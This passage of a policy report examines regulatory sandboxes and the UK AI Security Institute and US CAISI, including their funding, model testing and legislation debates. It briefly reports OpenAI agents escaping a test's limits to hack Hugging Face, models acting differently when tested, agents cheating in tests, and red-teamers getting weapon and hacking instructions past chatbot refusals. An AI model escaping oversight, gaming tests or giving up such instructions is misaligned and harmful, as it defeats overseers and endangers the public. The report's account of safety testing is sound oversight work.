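With only 38 pairs, Hellmann and colleagues could easily have missed a real gain. Their statistical model also differs from the one behind the 15%, in which Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of the sandbox vary with a firm's age, its location and its chief executive's gender. Unless researchers first centre these traits on their averages, the main coefficient in such a model is the sandbox's effect for a firm that scores zero on every trait, here a brand-new company outside London with a female chief executive. Hellmann and colleagues used similar traits as ordinary controls and suggest that this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

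Another weakness of the staggered comparison is that firms already in the sandbox become part of the comparison group for later entrants, which distorts the result if the effect changes over time or differs between cohorts. Hellmann and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with methods that allow for such differences, and the overall gain in funding was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion seems to be that the FCA chose good firms and that the sandbox may have helped some of them raise money sooner.

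Hellmann and colleagues reported more positive results for other companies. Two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money. The researchers call this strong evidence, but that seems overstated because the link appears in only some of the quarters they tested, and the FCA may have favoured industries that were about to grow.

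Hellmann and colleagues' explanation involves the regulator's knowledge. When the FCA settles how a rule applies to one firm, competitors can expect the same treatment. For example, the UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could plan on doing the same. The researchers did not measure how often firms copy one another in this way.

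### Whether regulators learned anything

Hilary Allen, a law professor who has criticised sandboxes for years, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025) that data on capital and patents do not show how sandboxes have affected regulation, or whether the new products benefited anyone except the firms. The FCA's 2017 review of its own sandbox has the same bias towards benefits to firms. It listed four successes, and by Allen's reading, three of them most directly benefited the firms. The fourth was that the FCA had worked with firms to build consumer safeguards into their products.

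Cornelli and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily show that sandboxes make society better off, and that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability. Research across countries has also concentrated on funding. Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo compared nine countries that had a fintech sandbox with nine that did not, and found that sandboxes brought in more venture capital.

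Regulators could have learned a great deal despite this gap in the evidence. Allen gives several reasons to doubt that they did, and defenders of sandboxes have at least a partial answer to each.

Allen starts with who takes part. Firms volunteer for a sandbox, so officials see nothing of a company that designed its product to comply with the law from the start and needs no help, or of one that insists the law does not apply to it. The second kind may be the one they most need to understand. Defenders can reply that a skewed sample is better than none, and Allen grants that such knowledge may still be valuable. A regulator can also choose varied or difficult cases on purpose, which helps show how a rule applies to a new kind of product but not how common a problem is.

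Allen also worries about regulatory capture, especially the good-faith kind, known as cognitive capture. She thinks a sandbox makes this more likely because the regulator has chosen to nurture a firm and is partly responsible for its success. She borrows Deirdre Ahern's description of the regulator as a "cheerleader". Complicated technology also increases the risk.

Supporters of sandboxes answer that a regulator that keeps its distance depends just as much on AI companies for knowledge, and sees less. They add that a sandbox can include outside experts and consumer groups, so the regulator doesn't hear only from the company. Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether the regulator's staff can check what they see. Officials gain from working closely with a developer if they can rerun its bias tests themselves; otherwise they will mostly hear the developer's explanation of them.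 Neither side has much data on how often capture occurs.

Officials who want "their" firms to do well may also be reluctant to tell other regulators about the faults they find. Allen compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when separate agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across the financial system. The usual reply is to make reporting compulsory, and The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* notes that supporters put their hopes in the AI Act's annual national reports. Officials who want to protect their participants can still satisfy the requirement with a vague report.

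Allen also thinks that regulators can learn about technology without relaxing any rules. Many financial authorities have an innovation office, where staff advise start-ups and hear about their products. If firms value the advice most, the success of a sandbox is weak evidence for waivers. This criticism applies more to schemes like the UK's proposed AI Growth Lab than to the AI Act's sandboxes.

Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is out of date. She doubted that generative AI was useful enough to justify relaxing legal protections, citing wrong answers and slow business adoption in 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved so much since then that these examples are now weak evidence. Her point about money has held up better, because AI companies have had no trouble attracting capital. A 15% increase in fundraising, even if the effect is real and extends from finance to AI, would be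 a poor reason to open a sandbox for them.

### Waivers that did not become rules

Canada's securities regulators relied on sandboxes to develop their approach to online platforms where people trade and store cryptoassets. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) traced how the regulators used their powers during and after the trials.

The regulators did reduce the most serious danger, which was that a platform's managers would steal their clients' money or fail to look after it, so the sandbox was not simply a giveaway to the industry. Clients of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019, and of FTX, which collapsed in 2022, lost money in this way.

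But securities regulators had dealt for decades with the risk that firms lose their clients' assets, so they hardly needed a sandbox to recognise it. Sarro found that they tended to act on less familiar risks only after consumers had suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention to their inaction. This pattern counts against the claim that sandboxes help regulators anticipate problems.

The regulators were also slow to turn what they had learned into general rules. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms had nominally left the sandbox but were still operating under individual waivers. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without any public explanation. During 2023 and 2024, the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value, despite public statements suggesting that this broke the terms. A new company therefore could not rely on the waivers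 to learn what the regulators expected of it.

A defender could reasonably say of a trial period that individual terms were better than a ban or no supervision, and that it made sense to wait before fixing rules for such a fast-changing market. That defence is weak for an arrangement that continues long after the trial. Sarro would keep sandboxes as a testing ground for new ways to achieve existing goals such as consumer protection, and he asks when the law should oblige regulators to replace waivers with general rules. The designers of any AI sandbox that grants waivers would do well to set that date before the first company enters.

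### The cost, and the difficulty of crossing borders

According to Allen, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report on early fintech schemes said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report, by the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and that an innovation office might achieve similar results for less money.

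Ross Buckley and other legal scholars, whom Allen also cites, partly defend sandboxes. They think sandboxes became popular because regulators hoped to encourage innovation without much extra work, and that any serious attempt to help new firms requires staff who can talk to them. If they are right, much of the expense would remain if a government replaced its sandbox with an advice office.

Live tests may also be more useful for AI than they were for finance. A lawyer can often work out on paper whether a payment service needs a licence, but no one could discover the leak in Singapore's chatbot until it was running.

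Costs rise further when several countries take part. In October 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of financial regulators, invited firms to test products in more than one country at once. Applicants had to meet the entry criteria of every country where they wanted to operate. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. The network had not held a second round by the time Allen wrote.

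This poor result does not mean that the products were bad. If a firm has an even chance of acceptance in each of three countries, and the decisions are independent, its chance of acceptance in all three is only one in eight. The EU's scheme arguably avoids much of this problem, because companies deal with a single AI Act and one country's sandbox has legal effect in the others. Officials from different countries would still need to agree on a test for joint sandboxes, which is slow even under a shared law.

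### Norway's data protection sandbox

Some of the best evidence on what regulators learn from an AI sandbox comes from Norway, where the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, took on its first sandbox projects in 2021. For *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, Paul and Åm (2025) read the agency's project plans and exit reports, studied recordings of its seminars and interviewed three of its officials. They could describe how the sandbox works and what its staff think of it, but these methods could not measure its effects. The three officials were also judging their own agency's work.

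Datatilsynet got the idea for its sandbox partly from a visit to England and talks with the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which ran a data protection sandbox on subjects from genomics to digital currencies. Both sandboxes offer only guidance. The first two Norwegian rounds attracted 46 applications for eight places. By the end of 2024, the authority had completed 16 projects, most of which lasted three to six months. Most of the projects involved the public sector, including hospitals, schools and the police.

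Paul and Åm cite a 2023 evaluation showing that the sandbox's budget grew from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022, when the funding became permanent. Each project normally takes half of a manager's time and involves two other specialists, such as a lawyer and a technologist. That is a lot for an agency whose 68 staff had more than 4,200 new cases and 119 inspections to handle in 2023. One official said it was "really hard to prioritize resources" between the sandbox and enforcement.

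For that money, officials saw problems that would have been hard to find in a company's documents. In one project, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gave 15 people full access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software. Copilot could read every email and document that its user could, so if a student requested special exam arrangements on health grounds by email, it would have access to that medical information. It could also create new sensitive data, for instance by assessing how people felt during a meeting. Datatilsynet advised organisations to map their data and limit the tasks they give the assistant, and the university decided against full deployment. A study that measured only investment or product launches would count this project as a failure, although it may have prevented a serious privacy breach.

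The other crucial question is whether any rules changed. In a project with NAV, the national welfare agency, Datatilsynet concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for using people's data to develop a tool for managing sick leave. It recommended changing the law. By the time Paul and Åm wrote, nothing seemed to have happened, which surprised the officials because NAV is large and politically influential. The regulator had published a clear finding but had no power to change the law itself.

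Datatilsynet also uses lessons from the sandbox when it comments formally on proposed laws, as Norwegian agencies do. Paul and Åm believe that this influences how rules are written, but they do not trace any change to a specific comment. Officials hoped that the projects would also help them ask better questions during inspections, though they could not yet give an example. There is therefore good evidence of learning in individual projects, but little evidence that it has affected rules or enforcement.

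Norway's approach addresses some of Allen's worries better than others. The authority publishes its exit reports and makes openness a condition of entry, so other regulators can use what it learns. It also chooses projects that raise questions many organisations share, and selects a mix of experienced participants and newcomers. However, it rejects clearly illegal projects without fully explaining to the public how it decides which projects those are.

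The evidence on whether sandbox participants capture regulators is mixed. Datatilsynet told the Norwegian Police University College that it had no legal basis for processing live chatroom conversations to detect people who groom children, which is evidence against capture. But one official involved in the NAV project said that when the law stood in the way of innovation, the authority would engage with the problem, for example by pressing the ministry to change the law. Some of those obstacles come from the data protection law that Datatilsynet enforces. The official may have been right that a sensible use lacked a legal basis, but an agency that lobbies for a participant's project will find it harder to inspect that project impartially later.

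It is uncertain how far Norway's lessons apply to fields where the main questions are clinical or technical. In a 2024 study, Macrae and Ansell closely observed a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnostic services and described officials who knew there were gaps in their knowledge and used the sandbox to fill them. The UK medicines regulator has a sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock. The equivalent of Norway's legal question for such a scheme is whether its tests change the safety evidence that manufacturers must provide.

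### Sandboxes in countries without an AI law

The case for using sandboxes to learn may be strongest in countries that have no AI law yet. Lawmakers can use a sandbox to find out which problems need a rule before the technology spreads so widely that the rule comes too late. Governments with few technical staff may also have no cheaper way to see how AI products work. Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand have planned or opened AI sandboxes, and the official documents for them emphasize learning.

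Colombia has gone further than most by following a sandbox with published guidance. It set up the sandbox to show how developers could build data protection into AI products from the start, an approach called privacy by design. In 2024 it issued its first official guidelines on AI and data protection, which call for stronger anonymisation and detailed records of how developers design their systems.

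The order of events suggests, but does not show, that the sandbox caused the change. Colombia already favoured privacy by design when it opened the sandbox, so it might have issued similar guidelines without it. The projects are most likely to have influenced the practical details, such as what the records should contain.

Allen's objection to relaxing rules is weaker in these countries because they have no AI law to relax, although privacy and consumer laws still apply. Her concern about self-selection is more serious there. In the EU, an unrepresentative group of companies can influence how officials interpret an existing law, but in a country still writing its AI law, such a group could influence what the law covers. That country's government should also seek evidence about companies that did not join the sandbox, through complaints, inspections or its own tests of products already on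 sale.

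## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models without legal powers

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its government learns about the most capable models mainly from AISI, whose staff test them before release if the developer agrees. In April 2026 this arrangement let British officials test a model that no other government outside the United States could test, but in September it broke down for 17 days.

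### From taskforce to laboratory

The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The Star traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting that year, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the pace of AI's advance surprised even them.

The taskforce had to recruit almost from nothing. In September 2023, after 11 weeks, it reported having an advisory board and a few professors from Cambridge and Oxford, according to the timeline on the AI Security Institute's website. Sunak announced the permanent body, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park that November. Another 23 researchers started work between October 2023 and February 2024. The technical staff passed 30 by May 2024 and 100 by mid-2026.

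The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The Star mentions £360 million of government money but gives no period for it. That would be about five and a half years of funding at the current rate, so it is almost certainly a total for several years. The annual sum is many times what AISI's American counterpart gets. AISI also has priority on more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This helps its independence, since a laboratory that ran its tests on the developers' machines would also depend on their goodwill for computing.

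In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's work seems to have changed less, since in 2026 AISI still listed research on how AI might influence people's views and on whether AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend.

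### How AISI tests a model

AISI can test a model that is already on sale much as any customer could, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release, while there is still time to fix any problems it finds. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park to submit new models, and AISI had started pre-release testing by February 2024. That April it agreed with its US counterpart to share access and test jointly. Late in the year the two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

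With a hundred specialists, AISI cannot test for everything, so it concentrates on severe dangers that a government would have to deal with itself, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that evade human control. Its listed research areas do not include demographic bias, which Spain's sandbox looked for. Britain leaves such problems to the regulators for each field, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that many of them lack resources, powers and technical expertise. AISI therefore has deep knowledge of a narrow set of dangers, and a minister with a question about hiring software would have to ask somebody else.

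For each danger, AISI tests both a model's abilities and its safeguards. In spring 2026 AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A reporter also watched four of the specialists get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot that had at first refused. Officials need both results because poor safeguards matter little on a model that cannot do anything dangerous.

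AISI also wrote Inspect, software for running such tests, and released it free in April 2024. Testers can use it to give a model tools, hold a longer conversation with it, and have a second model mark its answers. Other national institutes, including the American one, now use Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Governments that run the same tasks on the same software can compare their results, but they will also all miss whatever the software fails to detect.

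After a test, AISI shares the details privately with the developer, which tries to fix any problems and reports back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats. In mid-2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. This gave AISI an unusually direct route to ministers, since a finding could reach Downing Street without first going through a regulator.

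AISI publishes only some of its findings. It releases evaluations of some individual models and, since December 2025, a Frontier AI Trends Report that draws on two years of tests. Pooled results can show how fast abilities are growing without revealing a particular model's weaknesses to attackers.

### The Mythos test

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because the company feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Such a warning also advertises the product, so any government with banks and hospitals to protect had reason to want an independent check. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got access for safety testing.

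The institute's staff ran the simulated attack on a corporate network, which Mythos completed in three of ten attempts. This proves that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often. By a standard statistical calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate may matter less than it seems, because a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and in a real company the first failed attempt might alert them.

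AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, though the testing may have taken longer because AISI could have had the model beforehand. Six days is still fast for a government publication, and probably possible only for a team that has its test built before a model arrives. It would have been too slow for the order on Fable 5 two months later, which came three days after release. An official who has to decide that quickly can use only what testers learned before the launch.

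Security experts cited the findings widely, but it is hard to name a government decision that depended on them. Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos, and any advice AISI gave British agencies on protecting their own systems is not public. The test did help show what governments were facing. By May, AISI had also found that an OpenAI model could complete the same attack much faster than a human, so the danger was not limited to Mythos and withholding that model could not contain it for long.

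### What the testers cannot see

AISI's staff do not receive information about how companies train and build their top models, according to The Star. AISI's own website, however, mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies explain their general methods in confidence but withhold the data and training records.

A good result proves less when testers can see only the finished model. If a new model fails every biology task, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to refuse, in which case somebody might later undo the training. Testers have to infer which it is from the model's behaviour. AISI is studying a similar problem, that a model might recognise a test and act differently during it.

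Testing models before release also comes too late to address the risks of companies' internal use of them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient controls on such use among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The committee's MPs are also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI can examine these models without asking permission once they are released, but by then nobody can recall them.

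AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It has good reason to, since a full account of how its staff got weapon instructions out of a chatbot would help others do the same. But outsiders then have to trust what AISI says about the quality of its work, much as officials used to rely on what the companies said about their own.

### Trust or dependence

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to considerable practical success. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, a figure they take from its parent department's annual report. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, told The New York Times in an article republished by The Star that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Engineers trying to fix a problem will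 probably tell each other more than they would tell an inspector who could fine them, because a company facing a fine would have lawyers check every document and hand over only what the law required. AISI also started work within months, while Parliament might have spent years on a bill that defined dangerous models as they were understood in 2023.

Developers can refuse to submit their models to AISI, and no amount of skill on the institute's part can fix this weakness. AISI's access to the first Mythos had been the best demonstration of its value, but five months later, in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

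Later that month the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Unlike the first, this one involved a foreign government's intervention, and AISI might have lost access even to a company that wanted to keep cooperating. The White House reversed its position after 17 days. On 3 December the Foreign Office said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that AISI was continuing to test the most capable models before deployment.

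So AISI depends on Washington as well as on the companies. It has some bargaining power because its technical skill lets it offer developers free expert testing, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly offer the same. They suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and research on neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace AI agents. This would make AISI less vulnerable to another refusal, but it would also leave AISI less able to tell ministers about the next model like Mythos, which is what they most need from it.

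Dependence on developers for access could also affect what AISI publishes. An institute that embarrasses a developer risks losing the chance to test its next model, so staff have a reason to soften bad news. There is no public evidence that they have done so, and their finding of major safety gaps in every leading model they tested is some evidence against it. But outsiders could not easily tell if AISI had softened a report or chosen not to write one.

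People also move between government and the AI companies. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is partly why they are good at the job. MPs worry more about people leaving government for the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Clifford is a former AI adviser to the prime minister and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's case does not involve AISI directly, but few British officials and advisers understand frontier AI, and the companies can afford to hire any of them.

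### The argument over compulsory tests

MPs had doubts about voluntary access within months of the Bletchley Park summit. By May 2024, AISI had reportedly been unable to get some models before release, and the science committee raised this in a report covered by Computer Weekly. According to Wired-Gov, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that failed to submit its models. Naming developers would have needed no new law and might have influenced a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

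The Labour government elected that July at first promised more. It agreed with the committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to give AISI a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute cites press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, presumably including their promise to submit models for testing.

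The government presented a statutory footing for AISI as a way to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. Statutory status would have made AISI harder for a future minister to close, but a developer could still have refused to let it test a model unless the proposed binding rules also passed. Neither plan has become law.

By April 2026 the government's tone had changed. When asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

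Then in July OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Onwurah asked by letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that. Narayan (2026) told the business committee in late September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human control, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

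This argument is weak. A lawyer quoted by Breese said Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a lawsuit from the owners. The argument also concerns models that companies might build in Britain, while AISI mostly tests models that American companies build in the United States and sell to British customers.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better case on 6 December, when he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, explains the worry that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If Britain made testing a condition of sale, they could decide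 the British market was not worth the trouble, and British companies and hospitals would lose tools that their competitors had, including tools for finding holes in their own security.

How serious that risk is depends on what the law would require. Developers already give AISI early access most of the time, so a narrow duty to do so, with a short deadline for the testers, would burden them little in a normal month. It would matter most in a month like September 2026, when such a law would have forced an American company that obeyed the White House to delay its British launch until the US reviews were over. A delay of about 17 days would be inconvenient but would hardly cut Britain off from frontier models. But Britain would face the same delay whenever the US government chose to impose one. A broader law, with fines and a power to stop releases, would give companies more reason to stay away.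 The EU has claimed such powers, but it has a much larger market to bargain with.

The business committee took the opposite view from Reynolds three weeks before the minister spoke. In its report, the committee praises AISI's "invaluable work" but argues that this is not enough, because cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last point is probably the strongest argument for legislation. If AISI had concluded in April that Anthropic should not give Mythos to some of its chosen partners, and Anthropic had disagreed, AISI could have told ministers, and ministers could have telephoned the company. The committee wants the government to have the power to restrict or halt deployment. There is a case for giving that power to a separate regulator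 rather than to AISI, so that companies could still talk frankly to the testers.

### What ministers do with the findings

The government has been more willing to fund AISI than to give it legal powers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an AI package on 24 October 2026, ahead of the Budget. The package included an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money for AISI is nearly two years' worth of its present budget. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget of 28 October confirmed more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms combined.

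A month later, on 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Downing Street published the four-page letter the next day, and Burnham warned publicly that AI could improve faster than people can control it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can control it* (2026), he cited AISI's finding that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves, had sped up sharply in recent months. Burnham also wrote about AI that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs.

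Few government laboratories get such a hearing, but within a week Reynolds had ruled out a domestic law. Burnham instead wants an international agreement on four guardrails, and has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new technical standards for other countries to discuss. If those countries adopt them, AISI will have shaped rules well beyond Britain. So far, its evidence has influenced the prime minister's statements on AI more than companies' obligations.

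AISI's place within the government is unclear. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026, letters from Parliament placed Narayan in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that the old department's work has been divided or absorbed. But *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) appeared on a web page whose footer still named the old department as AISI's home, though the footer may be out of date. AISI's location matters because a business department tries to attract companies, and might be slower than the Cabinet Office to pass on bad news about an investor's model.

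### Who checks AISI

Parliament has had some trouble scrutinising the institute. The business committee asked to meet AISI in July 2026 for its inquiry into AI and got no confirmation for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, told de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI's staff may have been busy, since two of the companies whose models they test were in the news for serious security incidents that summer. But AISI keeps much of its research private, which gives it more reason to meet the MPs who oversee it.

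MPs also struggle to get information directly from the companies. In November the committee asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused on commercial grounds. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. MPs therefore need someone in government who has seen such material and can tell them whether the public version is fair. AISI would be the natural choice, but Anthropic is not obliged to show it the full report either.

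It is unclear whether anyone independent has evaluated AISI's results. The business committee's November report is mostly about gaps in the law, and none of its chapters assesses whether AISI's tests have improved decisions. Finding the vulnerabilities described in the annual report of AISI's department was a real achievement, but a count of them cannot show how many the developers would have found without help. An auditor with access to the private reports could start with that question by comparing what AISI told each developer with what the developer's own testers already knew.

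## The US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI

AISI's American counterpart has had three names in three years. In June 2026 the White House assigned part of its area of work to other agencies and reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on AI models.

### A testing unit inside a measurement agency

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards and helps industries agree on technical standards. NIST is not an AI regulator, so the institute, like AISI, relied on developers to submit their models. Congress had not established the institute by law, so any later commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it.

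The first agreements with developers came in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include other frontier developers. The institute also published its first joint tests with AISI in 2024, and that November it brought together similar institutes from other countries in San Francisco.

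President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the center as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. That description is fair for the center's testing, but less so for the rest of its mandate.

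### The two mandates compared

The middle column below combines the tasks in the 2023 announcement with what the institute later did. The right-hand column follows the duties that Commerce announced in June 2025, which SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reproduced at the time.

| Duty | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | For the safety, security and testing of models | Kept, but for security, and with help for industry's voluntary standards |
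| Testing developers' models | By voluntary agreement | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Work with other agencies | Led a task force on national security risks | Kept |
| AI-generated content | Standards for showing whether content is authentic | Dropped |
| Effects already being felt | Test environments for researchers studying new risks and known impacts | Dropped |
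| Work abroad | Convened a network of safety institutes | Changed to resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and securing US dominance of standards |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Added: abilities, hidden backdoors, foreign influence, and how widely other countries' systems are spreading |
| Relations with industry | Not listed as a separate duty | Added: main point of contact in government |

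Some of the dropped work continues elsewhere in NIST. In slides from March, NIST (2026) described a programme at its Information Technology Laboratory on the risks and impacts of AI in use, and another that covers deepfakes. But the narrower view of risk also extends beyond CAISI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

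The word "demonstrable" could have been a more serious restriction. Testers can demonstrate that a model writes working malware, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would escape its developer's control. CAISI's staff have still kept working on related problems. They published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, and in autumn 2026 they issued advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models.

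The new mandate also makes one small centre responsible for both testing American models and helping them succeed abroad. A foreign government may reasonably wonder whether the centre would publish a result that hurt American sales. This conflict does not make its findings wrong, and outsiders can check those about downloadable models, though not those from private tests of unreleased American models.

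The centre changed much less when it took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump said in late September 2026 that the government would officially rename AI "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The duties now listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

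### How much money it has

Published figures for CAISI's budget run from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Annual sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress appropriated for 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's own figure for the same year |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | The amount in a House bill |
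| $27 million or $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | A think tank's estimate of what CAISI's tasks would cost |
| About $100 million | A legislator's estimate of what it needs |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) uses a baseline of $11.0 million. The difference is probably due to accounting, because published totals for NIST's AI work also differ by $1 million. A coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) gives that total as $55 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July hearing, draws on NIST's budget papers and gives $56 million.

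For 2027, NIST asked for $17.0 million more for AI, of which $16.053 million was to expand CAISI and $0.947 million was for adjustments to the existing AI budget. Adding the $16.053 million to $11 million gives the committee's figure of $27 million. Gates and Szakal's figure of $28 million seems to include the whole increase.

The $15 million estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. It includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The estimate is a reasonable measure of what CAISI could spend in 2026, but a poor guide to later years, which the loan does not cover.

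The two highest figures are estimates of need. IFP estimated the cost of each task in the AI Action Plan, including $24.6 million a year to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and track the state of AI. With computing, contracts and support staff, the total came to $84 million. IFP is not neutral, since it wants a bigger CAISI and also signed the coalition letter, but it published its assumptions. It estimated that a CAISI able to run only basic tests would cost $26 million, close to the administration's request.

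Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that amount in committee and then withdrawn it, because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that it could use more money.

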